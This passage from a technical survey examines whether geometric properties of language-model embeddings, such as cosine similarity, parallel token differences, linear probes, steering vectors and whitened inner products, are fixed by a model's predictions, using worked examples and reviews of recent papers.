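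One of their remedies is to compare predictions instead of vectors, so two items are similar if the model predicts similar users for them. In a language model, we could compare two texts by their centred next-token logits, which are the same in every equivalent model. For x₁ and x₂ these are (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 1.5, −1.5, 0.5), and their cosine is 0 in both models. This comparison gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, which amounts to choosing a particular inner product for the embeddings.

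### When cosine similarity can work

Steck and colleagues acknowledge that many papers report good results with cosine similarity. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that the cosines can't be derived from the predictions alone. Training, architecture or a further objective may still produce useful cosines. For them to be reliably useful, something other than the predictions must determine the angles, and those angles must reflect similarity of meaning.

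Some training methods determine the angles between vectors by design. Bouhsine (2026) argues in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, a reply to Steck and colleagues, that the problem comes from training with dot products and then measuring cosines. Models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, instead scale every vector to length 1 before computing the training error. Bouhsine agrees that scaling the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions.

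Bouhsine's proof that unit length removes the ambiguity needs more varied vectors than it assumes. The unit vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) span the plane, but multiplying their first coordinates by about 1.28 and their second by 0.8 keeps both lengths at 1 and changes their cosine from −0.28 to 0.18. With enough vectors in different directions, no such stretching keeps every length at 1, for the same reason as in models with RMSNorm.

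Requiring the embeddings to have uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance also fixes the angles, because only rotations and reflections preserve this property. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, analyse models trained under this requirement to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing, such as two captions of one image. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the solution is unique up to a rotation or reflection. They contrast this with next-token prediction, which leaves more freedom, although a final normalisation layer can narrow the difference.

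Ordinary weight decay is a less certain remedy for language models. It penalises the unembeddings directly, as in the second objective of Steck and colleagues, but it penalises the weights of the network that computes f rather than the embeddings. The proof for two penalised tables therefore does not apply.

If nothing in the design fixes the angles, training would have to arrive at similar ones each time. The angles can be similar even if the matrix A relating two training runs is not an exact rotation. If A stretches no direction more than κ times as much as any other, it can change the cosine of two perpendicular vectors from 0 to at most (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1). This limit is 0.095 for κ = 1.1, which keeps the angle within 5.5° of a right angle, but it rises to 0.6 for κ = 2 and 0.98 for κ = 10.

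Training may prefer some stretchings to others. The 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues cites an argument that measures of similarity between networks should ignore only rotations and reflections, because the relative sizes of a network's activations matter for its task and because gradient descent behaves the same way after a rotation but not after a general linear map. When Carrington and colleagues rescaled GloVe's coordinates at random 1,000 times, the original vectors scored near the top of the range. This suggests that training had found better coordinates than chance would. However, some of the random factors were close to zero and nearly deleted a coordinate, which may account for many of the low scores.

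Even well-determined angles may be a poor guide to meaning. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines from their second objective are the best measure of similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that, across 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning, the cosine was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of a word's frequency. That would make it about 0.1 lower for a word 1,000 times as common, so a fixed threshold for "similar" would miss more matches among common words than among rare ones. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) recommends checking each text encoder's geometry before relying on its cosines.

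## Parallel differences, linear probes and steering directions

Researchers report that differences between token vectors are parallel, that a linear classifier can read a fact off a text's vector, and that adding a fixed vector steers the output. These "linear properties" are more likely than properties of lengths and angles to hold in every model with the same predictions, because invertible linear maps keep parallel lines parallel but can change lengths and angles. Marconato and colleagues showed that, in essence, a linear property holds in all models with the same predictions if we can restate it as a relation between output probabilities.

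### Parallel differences mean proportional log-odds

Two vectors u and v are parallel in a subspace V if P_V u = βP_V v for some nonzero number β. Since β can be negative, vectors that point in opposite directions count as parallel. If β = 1 for the differences "woman" − "man" and "queen" − "king", the four tokens form a parallelogram. This condition is stronger than parallelism and gives the familiar word analogy, "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen".

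Marconato and colleagues prove that the two differences are parallel in N, the subspace of the unembeddings that affects predictions, exactly when there is a nonzero β such that, for every text x,

log [p(woman|x) / p(man|x)] = β log [p(queen|x) / p(king|x)].

To see why, let u = g(woman) − g(man) and v = g(queen) − g(king). Since Z(x) cancels, the two log-odds are f(x)·u and f(x)·v. The parts of u and v outside N don't affect these dot products, so if P_N u = βP_N v, then f(x)·u = βf(x)·v for every text.

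For the converse, suppose that f(x)·u = βf(x)·v for every text x, and let w = u − βv. Then w is orthogonal to every embedding, so P_F w = 0. It also lies in G, the span of the shifted unembeddings, so P_G w = w. Hence P_F P_G w = P_F w = 0. N is by definition the orthogonal complement of the kernel of P_F P_G, so P_N w = 0 and P_N u = βP_N v.

In the four-token example, both differences are (1, 0) in the original model and (1, −1) in the transformed one, so they remain parallel but change direction. After x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, the log-odds of "woman" against "man" are 1, 2, 3 and −1. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the same, so β = 1.

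The condition must hold for every text, so exact parallelism is a demanding requirement for a real model. After "God save the", the odds of "queen" against "king" depend on who is on the throne, but there is no reason for the odds of "woman" against "man" to change with them. However, the condition concerns probabilities, not meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that differences between random strings could also be parallel if their probabilities happened to have this symmetry.

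If two models make the same predictions, two vectors in G are parallel in N if and only if the corresponding vectors of the other model are parallel in its subspace N′ (their Theorem 15). For differences between tokens, this follows from the result above, because equivalent models have the same log-odds. In a diverse model, N is the whole space, so ordinary parallelism holds in all equivalent models of the same width or in none.

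Without diversity, parallelism can fail outside N. If we again move the unembedding of "woman" 100 units along an unused third axis, "woman" − "man" becomes (1, 0, 100) while "queen" − "king" stays (1, 0, 0), so the angle between them is 89.4°. Their projections onto N, the plane of the first two axes, are still identical.

### Appending a question to a text

The other linear properties concern what happens when a question follows a text. Let s be a text, q a query such as "What is the written language?", and s+q the text followed by the query. The model has relational linearity for q on a subspace V of G if there are a matrix R and a vector r such that, for every text s,

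P_V f(s+q) = P_V(Rf(s) + r).

After the query is appended, the embedding's projection onto V is an affine function of the original embedding f(s), meaning a linear map plus a constant. The researcher chooses V, usually so that it contains the differences between the likely replies. A second subspace, V_q = Im(RᵀP_V), contains the directions of f(s) that affect this projection.

Suppose the query in the four-token model is "and a monarch of the same sex is a". V is the first axis, which contains "queen" − "king". Let the first row of R be (2, 0) and the first coordinate of r be −1. The rest of R and r doesn't matter, because V does not include the second axis. If f₁(s) is the first coordinate of f(s), the log-odds of "queen" against "king" after the query are 2f₁(s) − 1, which gives 1, 3, 5 and −3 for x₁ to x₄. V_q is also the first axis.

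Marconato and colleagues define three further properties in terms of queries. Their definitions compare with the others as follows:

| Property | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel differences | The log-odds of two token pairs are proportional after every text | "Woman" : "man" equals "queen" : "king" |
| Relational linearity | P_V f(s+q) is an affine function of f(s) | The first coordinate becomes 2f₁(s) − 1 |
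| Linear subspace | For each token difference u in the subspace, some γ in G gives f(s)·u = γ·(f(s+q) − r) | With u = (1, 0), γ = (0.5, 0) |
| Linear probing | softmax(Wf(s) + b) gives the probabilities of the chosen replies after s+q | "Queen" gets 0.73 after x₁ and q, if "king" is the only alternative |
| Linear steering | Adding some vector to f(s) changes the affine map's reply to one query but not to others | Adding (1, 0) raises the log-odds of "queen" after q by 2 |

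The linear subspace property relates a model's next-token predictions after a text to its replies to a question about that text. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the direction from "Roma" to "Rome" might have this property for a query about whether a text is in English or Italian. If so, how strongly the model prefers "Rome" to "Roma" after the text would determine how strongly it prefers "English" to "Italian" after the query.

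Relational linearity implies the linear probing property. If V contains the difference between two replies y and y′, their log-odds after the query are (g(y) − g(y′))·(Rf(s) + r). A probe with weights Rᵀg(y) and bias r·g(y) for each reply y gives the same log-odds. Relational linearity also implies the linear subspace property for V_q if V_q lies within G.

This kind of probing is stricter than usual because the probe must reproduce the model's own reply probabilities exactly, for every text. Researchers normally train a probe on labels that people have assigned, such as the language of each text, and the probe succeeds if most embeddings fall on the correct side of a plane. High accuracy on human labels is therefore not enough to show that a model has the property.

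Some queries satisfy relational linearity trivially. If a query instructs the model to answer "42" whatever text came before, and the model does so, then f(s+q) is constant on G and R can be zero. Marconato and colleagues also define two queries as paraphrases if their replies have proportional log-odds after every text. If the embeddings after each query vary enough, an invertible linear map relates the parts of the embeddings that determine the replies.

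Most evidence for relational linearity comes from earlier layers, to which the theorem does not apply. For example, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) takes the context "Tokyo is part of" and learns a linear map from the vector for "Tokyo" in a middle layer to the vector for "Japan" in a later one. The definition above instead compares two last-layer vectors, one before and one after the query.

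### When all equivalent models share a linear property

Theorem 14 of Marconato and colleagues concerns two models that make the same predictions. Suppose that the first model has relational linearity for q on V, that V lies in N, and that V_q lies in M, the subspace of the embeddings that affects predictions. Then the second model has relational linearity for q on the subspace V′ = Im(B⁺P_V), where B is the matrix that relates the two models' shifted unembeddings and B⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. The second model also meets the same two conditions, so if one model in an equivalence class has the property in this form, all of them do.

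We can see why by restating the property in terms of probabilities. Take any vector v in V. Relational linearity gives

v·f(s+q) = (Rᵀv)·f(s) + v·r.

The left side is a weighted sum of log-ratios after the query, because v is a weighted sum of shifted unembeddings. On the right, Rᵀv lies in V_q and therefore in M. Every vector in M is the projection onto F of some vector in G, and projecting onto F does not change a dot product with an embedding. So (Rᵀv)·f(s) is a weighted sum of log-ratios before the query. The whole equation therefore relates output probabilities to one another, and these probabilities are the same in every equivalent model. In the example, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" after the query are twice those of "woman" against "man" before it, minus 1.

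The condition on V only removes parts that have no effect on predictions. A query about something irrelevant to the next token can show why the condition on V_q is essential. Suppose the query asks whether a text began with a vowel, and two texts differ in this but have the same next-token probabilities. One model records the fact in an unused third coordinate and gives the texts the embeddings (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 0). An equivalent model does not record it and gives both texts the embedding (1, 2, 0). After the query, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" in both models are 4 for the first text and −4 for the second.

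In the first model, the log-odds are 8 times the third coordinate minus 4, so relational linearity holds for these texts. In the second model, the two embeddings are identical but the replies differ, so no function of f(s), linear or otherwise, can give the replies. The second model can still answer because attention lets it use the start of the text once the query arrives. A probe on its last layer would not distinguish the two texts, although the model has as much information about them as the first model does.

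Marconato and colleagues give a different counterexample, in which the unused part of one model's embeddings contains the squares of the other model's coordinates. A relation that is linear in the first model is then quadratic in the second.

In diverse models, M and N are the whole space, so both conditions always hold. Ordinary probes also carry over between equivalent models. If f(x) = Af′(x), a probe with weights W and bias b on the first model gives the same outputs as a probe with weights WA and bias b on the second. So if a linear probe can separate English from Italian texts in one model, some linear probe can do so in every equivalent model of the same width. But the angle between two probes' weight vectors can differ between models, so the probes for language and sentiment may be perpendicular in one model but not in another.

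### Steering vectors

People often compute a steering vector by averaging a model's embeddings over each of two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the vector is the average for Italian texts minus the average for English texts. Adding it to the embedding of "The king sits on the" should change the most likely next token from "throne" to "trono".

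Adding a vector v to f(x) changes the log-ratio of each token y to the pivot by v·g₀(y). If w is orthogonal to every shifted unembedding, then v + w and v have the same effect on the predictions. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 500) have the same effect in the earlier three-dimensional model P, where the third coordinate of every shifted unembedding is zero. Predictions therefore determine a last-layer steering vector only up to adding a vector orthogonal to all differences between unembeddings.

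A diverse model has no such directions, so the effect on all tokens determines v completely. But researchers rarely check all tokens. If we know only how much v favours "trono" over "throne", we know a single weighted sum of its coordinates. In a model of width 4,096, that leaves 4,095 dimensions in which v could vary.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity in the middle layers of two models, for five traits. Vectors from different extraction methods, and vectors altered by adding perpendicular components, had indistinguishable effects on behaviour in the tests. The vectors reliably steer the models, but the paper concludes that such tests do not show that a steering vector represents a particular concept. At the last layer of a diverse model, two different vectors could appear equivalent only if the tests did not measure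 part of the output distribution.

To get the same effect in an equivalent model, we must multiply a steering vector by A, whereas differences between unembeddings are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ. The common idea of using a difference between unembeddings as a steering vector can therefore produce different effects in equivalent models. In the original four-token model, adding "woman" − "man", which is (1, 0), raises the log-odds of "woman" against "man" by 1 and leaves those of "king" against "man" unchanged.

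In the transformed model, the same difference is (1, −1). Adding it to an embedding raises the log-odds of "woman" against "man" by 2 and lowers those of "king" against "man" by 1, so it now changes royalty as well as sex. The vector that has the original effect is A(1, 0) = (1, 0), which is no longer parallel to the difference between the unembeddings. Converting between unembedding differences and the vectors added to embeddings requires an inner product, which the predictions do not determine.

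Under the query-based definition of linear steering, the vector v must change the reply to a query q₀ without changing the replies to other queries q₁, …, q_m. Under relational linearity, adding v leaves the output of a query's affine map unchanged exactly when v is orthogonal to that query's subspace V_q. So a suitable v exists if and only if the subspace for q₀ is not contained in the span of the other queries' subspaces.

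Proposition 19 of Marconato and colleagues uses the union of those subspaces instead of their span, which does not guarantee that a steering vector exists. Suppose the subspaces for two other queries are the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane, and the subspace for q₀ is the diagonal. The diagonal meets the union of the axes only at zero, so the proposition's condition holds. But the only vector in the plane orthogonal to both axes is zero, so there is no steering vector.

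In an ordinary transformer, the last-layer vector at one position goes only to the output layer, so later positions do not receive it. Adding v to f(s) changes the result of the formula Rf(s) + r, but it does not change the reply when we then append the query and run the network. To influence later tokens directly, we have to intervene in an earlier layer.

### Why plots show more parallelism than the theorem guarantees

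Marconato and colleagues end by asking why researchers regularly see parallelism in plots of whole vectors along their first principal components, when Theorem 15 guarantees it only within N. The plots suggest that the unused parts of the vectors are small, and that something keeps them small.

One explanation is that trained models are diverse, which leaves no unused parts, and the ranks that Carlini and colleagues measured support this. Another is that the architecture or the training algorithm favours certain members of the equivalence class. Marconato and colleagues do not choose between the two explanations.

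Diversity is probably not enough on its own, because it guarantees only that exactly parallel differences stay parallel. Suppose a model has the unembedding differences (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), which are 5.7° apart. We can multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding by 20 and divide the second coordinate of every embedding by 20 without changing any prediction. The differences become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The model is just as diverse as before, but the lines in a plot would no longer look parallel.

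Differences in real models are only roughly parallel, so how parallel they look depends on A. If they consistently look parallel across trained models, training must not be producing matrices like the one in this example. The strength of this argument depends on how consistent the pattern is, and researchers are more likely to publish plots that show the pattern than plots that don't.

### Why linear structure arises at all

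The theorems explain why equivalent models would share a linear property, but not why any model has it. For parallel differences, the link with log-odds explains part of this. If the odds of "woman" against "man" and of "queen" against "king" were exactly proportional in real text, every model that predicted the text perfectly would have parallel differences in N, however it was trained. This doesn't explain why the odds would be proportional in text, or why models show the pattern when the odds are only approximately proportional.

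*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified language in which each token stands for a unique combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a person is royal and whether they are male. A context settles some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not sex.

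Their first explanation is based on the data. Suppose that after every context that leaves sex open, the odds of the female token against the matching male token are the same, whatever the other concepts are. The differences "woman" − "man" and "queen" − "king" then have the same dot product with the embedding of every such context, so their projections onto the span of these embeddings are identical. But if the two sexes are equally likely, the dot products and projections are all zero, so the result is trivial.

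The condition holds if all concepts are independent, but in real text the odds of "woman" versus "man" vary with the subject. Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent.

Their second explanation is based on gradient descent. Some contexts rule out one value of a concept, so one token of each pair should get a probability of zero. The softmax can never reach zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart. Let f₁ and f₀ be the embeddings of a context that says "female" and one that says "male", and let v be the difference between a female token's unembedding and the matching male one's. Jiang and colleagues simplify the training loss for v to

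exp(−v·f₁) + exp(v·f₀).

They prove that if the embeddings are fixed, gradient descent turns the differences of all such token pairs towards the same direction. This happens because each difference has to separate the same two embeddings, and gradient descent on this loss is known to converge to the direction that separates them by the widest margin.

For example, let f₁ = (1, 1) and f₀ = (−1, 1), and start two differences 180° apart, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). With very small steps, the first coordinate of each difference grows without limit while the second shrinks towards zero. When the first coordinate reaches 3, the differences are about (3, 0.06) and (3, −0.06), and the angle between them is about 2°.

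Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which the embeddings are trained too, starting as perpendicular vectors of equal length. In this version, the differences between unembeddings also align with the difference between the embeddings f₁ and f₀. This alignment cannot follow from the predictions alone, because A changes embeddings and unembeddings differently. In the four-token example, an embedding difference of (1, 0) is parallel to "woman" − "man" in the original model but at 45° to it in the transformed one. If the result applies to real training, then training favours particular members of the equivalence class.

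The proofs cover one concept at a time, a simplified loss and unlimited training. Jiang and colleagues also tested the idea by training small models on data with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them. For the same concept, the average cosine similarity was 0.972 to 0.997 between unembedding differences, 0.971 to 0.985 between embedding differences, and 0.973 to 0.990 between embedding and unembedding differences. Since the dependencies were random, matching odds cannot be the only cause. Training with Adam gave a similar pattern.

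Whether a concept's directions are parallel also depends on the range of contexts in training. In an example with three concepts, a model that learned only about the first two represented the second concept by one direction when the first was "yes" and by another when it was "no". Training on more kinds of context made the directions parallel.

The evidence from a real model, LLaMA-2, is weaker. Differences between unembeddings were partly aligned for the same concept and almost perpendicular for different concepts. Jiang and colleagues also averaged the differences between the embeddings of the same sentences in French and Spanish. This average was more similar to the unembedding differences for matching language concepts than to those for most other concepts, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that natural language is more complex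 than the simulations and that a concept may need more than one dimension. The pattern fits their theory, but these cosines also depend on the coordinates of one trained model.

Other work studies which solutions training favours in different simplified models. Next-token prediction can have many solutions, and Thrampoulidis asks which one gradient descent selects when the context embeddings are fixed. *How Cross-Entropy Learns Data Modes* analyses a two-layer linear network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction. The network learns patterns in the data one after another. Its singular values grow without limit, and its logits converge only after normalisation. Similarly, in the example above, the direction converges but the length does not.

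The 2026 paper *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* addresses why linear probes can read some concepts more easily than others. It assumes a fixed list of features, which it calls interactions, and a representation with too few dimensions to hold them all. Training then favours features that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the features are orthogonal, each feature's priority depends on its frequency multiplied by its usefulness. A feature that occurs in 20% of contexts with a usefulness of 0.1 would take priority over one that occurs in 1% with a usefulness of 1, because 0.02 is more than 0.01.

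In general, though, the theory picks out a subspace rather than ranking individual features. It does so after rescaling the features to equalize their variances and remove correlations between them, and the subspace does not depend on the choice of basis. Identifiability is a similar reason to be cautious about treating single coordinates as the units of a representation. The paper reports that the predicted directions were the easiest to read in synthetic data, in transformers trained for the purpose and in pretrained language models, but were the best for steering only in the controlled settings.

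### Circles and other nonlinear features

Some features do not correspond to a single direction. Researchers have found tokens arranged in circles, as one might expect for the days of the week. Marconato and colleagues leave open whether all equivalent models share such patterns, but linear equivalence settles much of the question for diverse models of the same width.

An invertible matrix turns a circle into an ellipse. For example, four embeddings could be at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The matrix A from the four-token example moves them to (1, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −1). They still lie in a plane and go around the centre in the same order, but they are no longer all the same distance from it. A linear map still takes each point to the next. In the first model this map is a quarter turn J, and in the second it is AJA⁻¹, which also returns every point to its start after four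 steps. All the equivalent models therefore share the cycle, but the points lie on a circle in only some of them.

Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how we define it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a network trained on a board game. Linear probes for a stone's colour did poorly, but linear probes that distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is. If we write each of these as 1 or −1, the colour is their product, and a product is not a linear function of its factors. A linear probe can therefore fail on colour even if the network represents both factors linearly.

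## Choosing an inner product for the representation space

The angle between two vectors depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Every inner product has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix for which uᵀMu, the squared length of u, is positive for every nonzero u. The ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix as M. If we use the same M for all equivalent models, the angles depend on the arbitrary matrix A. But if we compute M from each model, it can change along with A and keep the angles the same. Several ways of computing M have this property, and they give different angles from one another.

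Multiplying the embeddings by A turns a difference u between unembeddings into A⁻ᵀu. The inner product of two such differences stays the same if M becomes AMAᵀ, because

(A⁻ᵀu)ᵀ(AMAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀv) = uᵀMv.

The vector Mu then becomes AMu, so it changes the same way an embedding does. Such an M therefore converts a difference between unembeddings, such as "woman" − "man", into a steering vector that has the same effect in every equivalent model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no fixed conversion can do this. For example, A = 2I doubles steering vectors and halves differences between unembeddings, so a fixed matrix K would need K(u/2) = 2Ku, which is true only if Ku = 0.

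### Making independent concepts perpendicular

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a concept, such as sex or language, as something that can change while everything else stays the same. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Sex and English-versus-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not. Park, Choe and Veitch choose M so that the unembedding directions of all causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and they call the resulting inner product a causal inner product.

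If u is the direction for sex and w the direction for language, adding Mu to an embedding changes the log-odds of a French word against its English translation in proportion to wᵀMu. This requirement makes the two directions perpendicular, so wᵀMu is zero and adding Mu changes the sex of the next word without changing its language.

Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If we draw a token at random, with equal probability for each, knowing that it is French should barely help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They make this assumption only about the vocabulary, since separable concepts may well be correlated in running text.

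Suppose the directions of d mutually separable concepts form a basis, and let G be the matrix whose columns are these directions, scaled to length 1. Because the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which is the average of (g(y) − ḡ)(g(y) − ḡ)ᵀ over all tokens. The assumption then implies Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. If D = I, then M = Σ⁻¹, which we can compute from the unembeddings without knowing any concepts.

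Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D, which leaves d free numbers. The basis concepts are perpendicular for any choice of D, but the choice changes angles involving vectors that combine several concepts. In the four-token example, the angle between "queen" − "man" and "woman" − "man" is 45° when M = I. If M has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, the angle is 71.6°, although sex and royalty are still perpendicular. The proof also requires as many mutually separable concepts as the model has dimensions (4,096 in the model they tested), and nobody has shown that language has that many.

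### Why the covariance gives the same angles in every equivalent model

Σ⁻¹ has the property we need even if one rejects the argument from concepts. When g(y) becomes A⁻ᵀg(y) + c, the shift c cancels in g(y) − ḡ, so Σ becomes A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹. Its inverse becomes AΣ⁻¹Aᵀ, which is the required change in M. The inverse exists exactly when the shifted unembeddings span the space, which is half of the diversity condition.

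Statisticians call the equivalent change of coordinates whitening. It subtracts the average unembedding and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the covariance matrix the identity. After whitening, the dot product of two unembedding differences u and v equals uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

In the original four-token model, both coordinates of the unembeddings have variance 0.25 and their covariance is zero, so Σ⁻¹ = 4I and "woman" − "man" is perpendicular to "king" − "man". In the transformed model, these differences are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are 135° apart under the ordinary dot product, and Σ⁻¹ has rows (8, 4) and (4, 4). This matrix maps (0, 1) to (4, 4), whose dot product with (1, −1) is 0, so the differences are perpendicular under the inner product defined by Σ⁻¹. It also maps (1, −1) to (4, 0), which is parallel to (1, 0), the vector that changes sex without changing royalty in that model.

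However, Σ gives every token the same weight, and the proof works for any other set of positive weights. Suppose we weight "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" by 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. In the original model, the variances are still 0.25, but the covariance of the two coordinates is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The inverse has rows (6.25, −3.75) and (−3.75, 6.25), and the cosine is −3.75/6.25 = −0.6. The angles between the two differences are:

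| Inner product | Original model | Transformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | 90° | 135° |
| Σ⁻¹ with equal weights | 90° | 90° |
| Σ⁻¹ with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 | 126.9° | 126.9° |

The weights also change the steering vector. In the original model, the unequal weights turn "woman" − "man" into (6.25, −3.75). Adding this vector makes "woman" more likely and "king" less likely, both relative to "man".

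Equal weights are therefore a convention that depends on the tokeniser. Equal weighting would produce the unequal weights above if the vocabulary had four variants each of "man" and "queen", such as capitalised forms, with the same unembeddings as the originals. Real vocabularies contain many such variants. *Zipfian Whitening*, which studies word vectors, points out that most whitening methods assume equal word frequencies, although real frequencies are very uneven. Weighting words by frequency significantly improved results on its tasks. Better results are a reason to choose certain weights for a task, but the resulting angles still do not follow from the model's predictions.

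The matching inner product for embeddings is f(x₁)ᵀΣf(x₂), which equals the product of the two texts' centred logits, averaged over all tokens.

### The tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested Σ⁻¹ on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 63 word pairs, including verb forms, plurals, sex, capitalisation and four pairs of languages. For each word pair, they measured how well the difference between its two vectors aligned with the average difference for the concept's other pairs. The alignment was much stronger than for 100,000 random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

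Most of the concept directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. The exceptions mostly made sense because the ten verb concepts were related to one another, as were the language pairs. Capitalisation was not perpendicular to most language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2. This would happen if the unembeddings varied about equally in all directions, since Σ⁻¹ would then be close to a multiple of I. But the dot product did not show the relation between English–French and the other language pairs, and it made the direction from frequent to rare words clearly non-perpendicular to many unrelated concepts. In a second model, Gemma-2B, the dot product did not reflect the meanings of the concepts at all, while the inner product defined by Σ⁻¹ still did.

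To test steering, the team collected 15 texts after which LLaMA-2 predicted "king", such as "Long live the", and added multiples of Σ⁻¹u to the texts' embeddings, where u is the direction for sex. This raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" relative to "king". "Queen" became the most likely token after "Long live the", while after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" came first and "queen" second. Adding a given multiple of Σ⁻¹u changes the log-odds by the same amount after every text, so the 15 texts amount to a single test, which measures essentially the same inner products as the comparison of concept directions.

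The team also showed that the French–Spanish direction distinguishes French from Spanish texts, while the direction for sex does not. This supports the claim that a language direction exists, but not the choice of Σ⁻¹, because the probe uses only dot products of embeddings with differences between unembeddings.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural pairs of opposite words. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) represents each of these concepts by a vector. Adding the vector for "animal" makes animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to each other. If it also favoured "dog" over "eagle", the vector would partly represent "mammal".

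The vector must therefore have the same dot product with the unembedding of every animal word. Its dot products with the unembeddings of all other tokens must also share a single value, which we can set to 0 by moving the origin. The value for animal words then fixes the vector's length, so we can meaningfully add and subtract the vectors of different concepts.

Suppose such vectors exist for "animal", "mammal" and "bird". Adding the "animal" vector must not change the odds of mammals against birds. Under a causal inner product, vectors for concepts that don't affect each other are perpendicular, so the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors is perpendicular to the "animal" vector. Likewise, the "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a part perpendicular to it. The vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" are the corners of a triangle, and larger sets of categories form polytopes,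 the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions.

The team tested these claims on Gemma-2B, which has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. From WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, they took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in Gemma's vocabulary. They whitened the unembeddings and estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. The held-out 30% scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When the team shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out members also scored close to 0.

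They then added vectors for broad contrasts to the embeddings and measured the change in log-odds between pairs of words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over word pairs:

| Vector added | Effect on that contrast | Narrower contrast | Effect on the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
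| Scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts hardly changed on average, but a change of 1.2 in an individual pair's log-odds multiplies its odds by about 3.3. The vectors in this test were also fitted to the full word lists, including the words used to measure the effect, which partly explains the large effects in the second column.

Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to 0, as the theory predicts. It was not close to 0 when the unembeddings were centred but not whitened. Results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

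### Does whitening create the right angles?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that these patterns would appear almost anywhere. In a space with a large number of dimensions d, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B.

Whitening alone tends to make the cosines between tokens small. Let the rows of a matrix H be the whitened unembeddings of n tokens in d dimensions. Their covariance matrix is the identity, so HᵀH = nI, and the squared entries of HᵀH add up to n²d. The entries of HHᵀ, which are the dot products between tokens, have the same sum of squares, so the average squared dot product is d. The average squared length is also d. If all the vectors have equal length, the average squared cosine over all pairs (including each token with itself) is therefore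 1/d, even in an untrained model. Near-zero cosines between unrelated concepts are thus weak evidence about what a model has learned, and larger cosines between related concepts, such as verb forms, are better evidence.

The relation between parent and child categories has a different explanation. Suppose "dog", "cat", "eagle" and "trout" have perpendicular vectors of length 1. If we represent a category by the average of its members, "animal" is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and "mammal" is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" gives (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which is perpendicular to "animal". We would also get a right angle if we replaced "mammal" with the average of any other subset, such as "dog" and "trout". Golechha and colleagues make the same point with six letters of the alphabet sorted into invented categories such as "blegg" and "rube".

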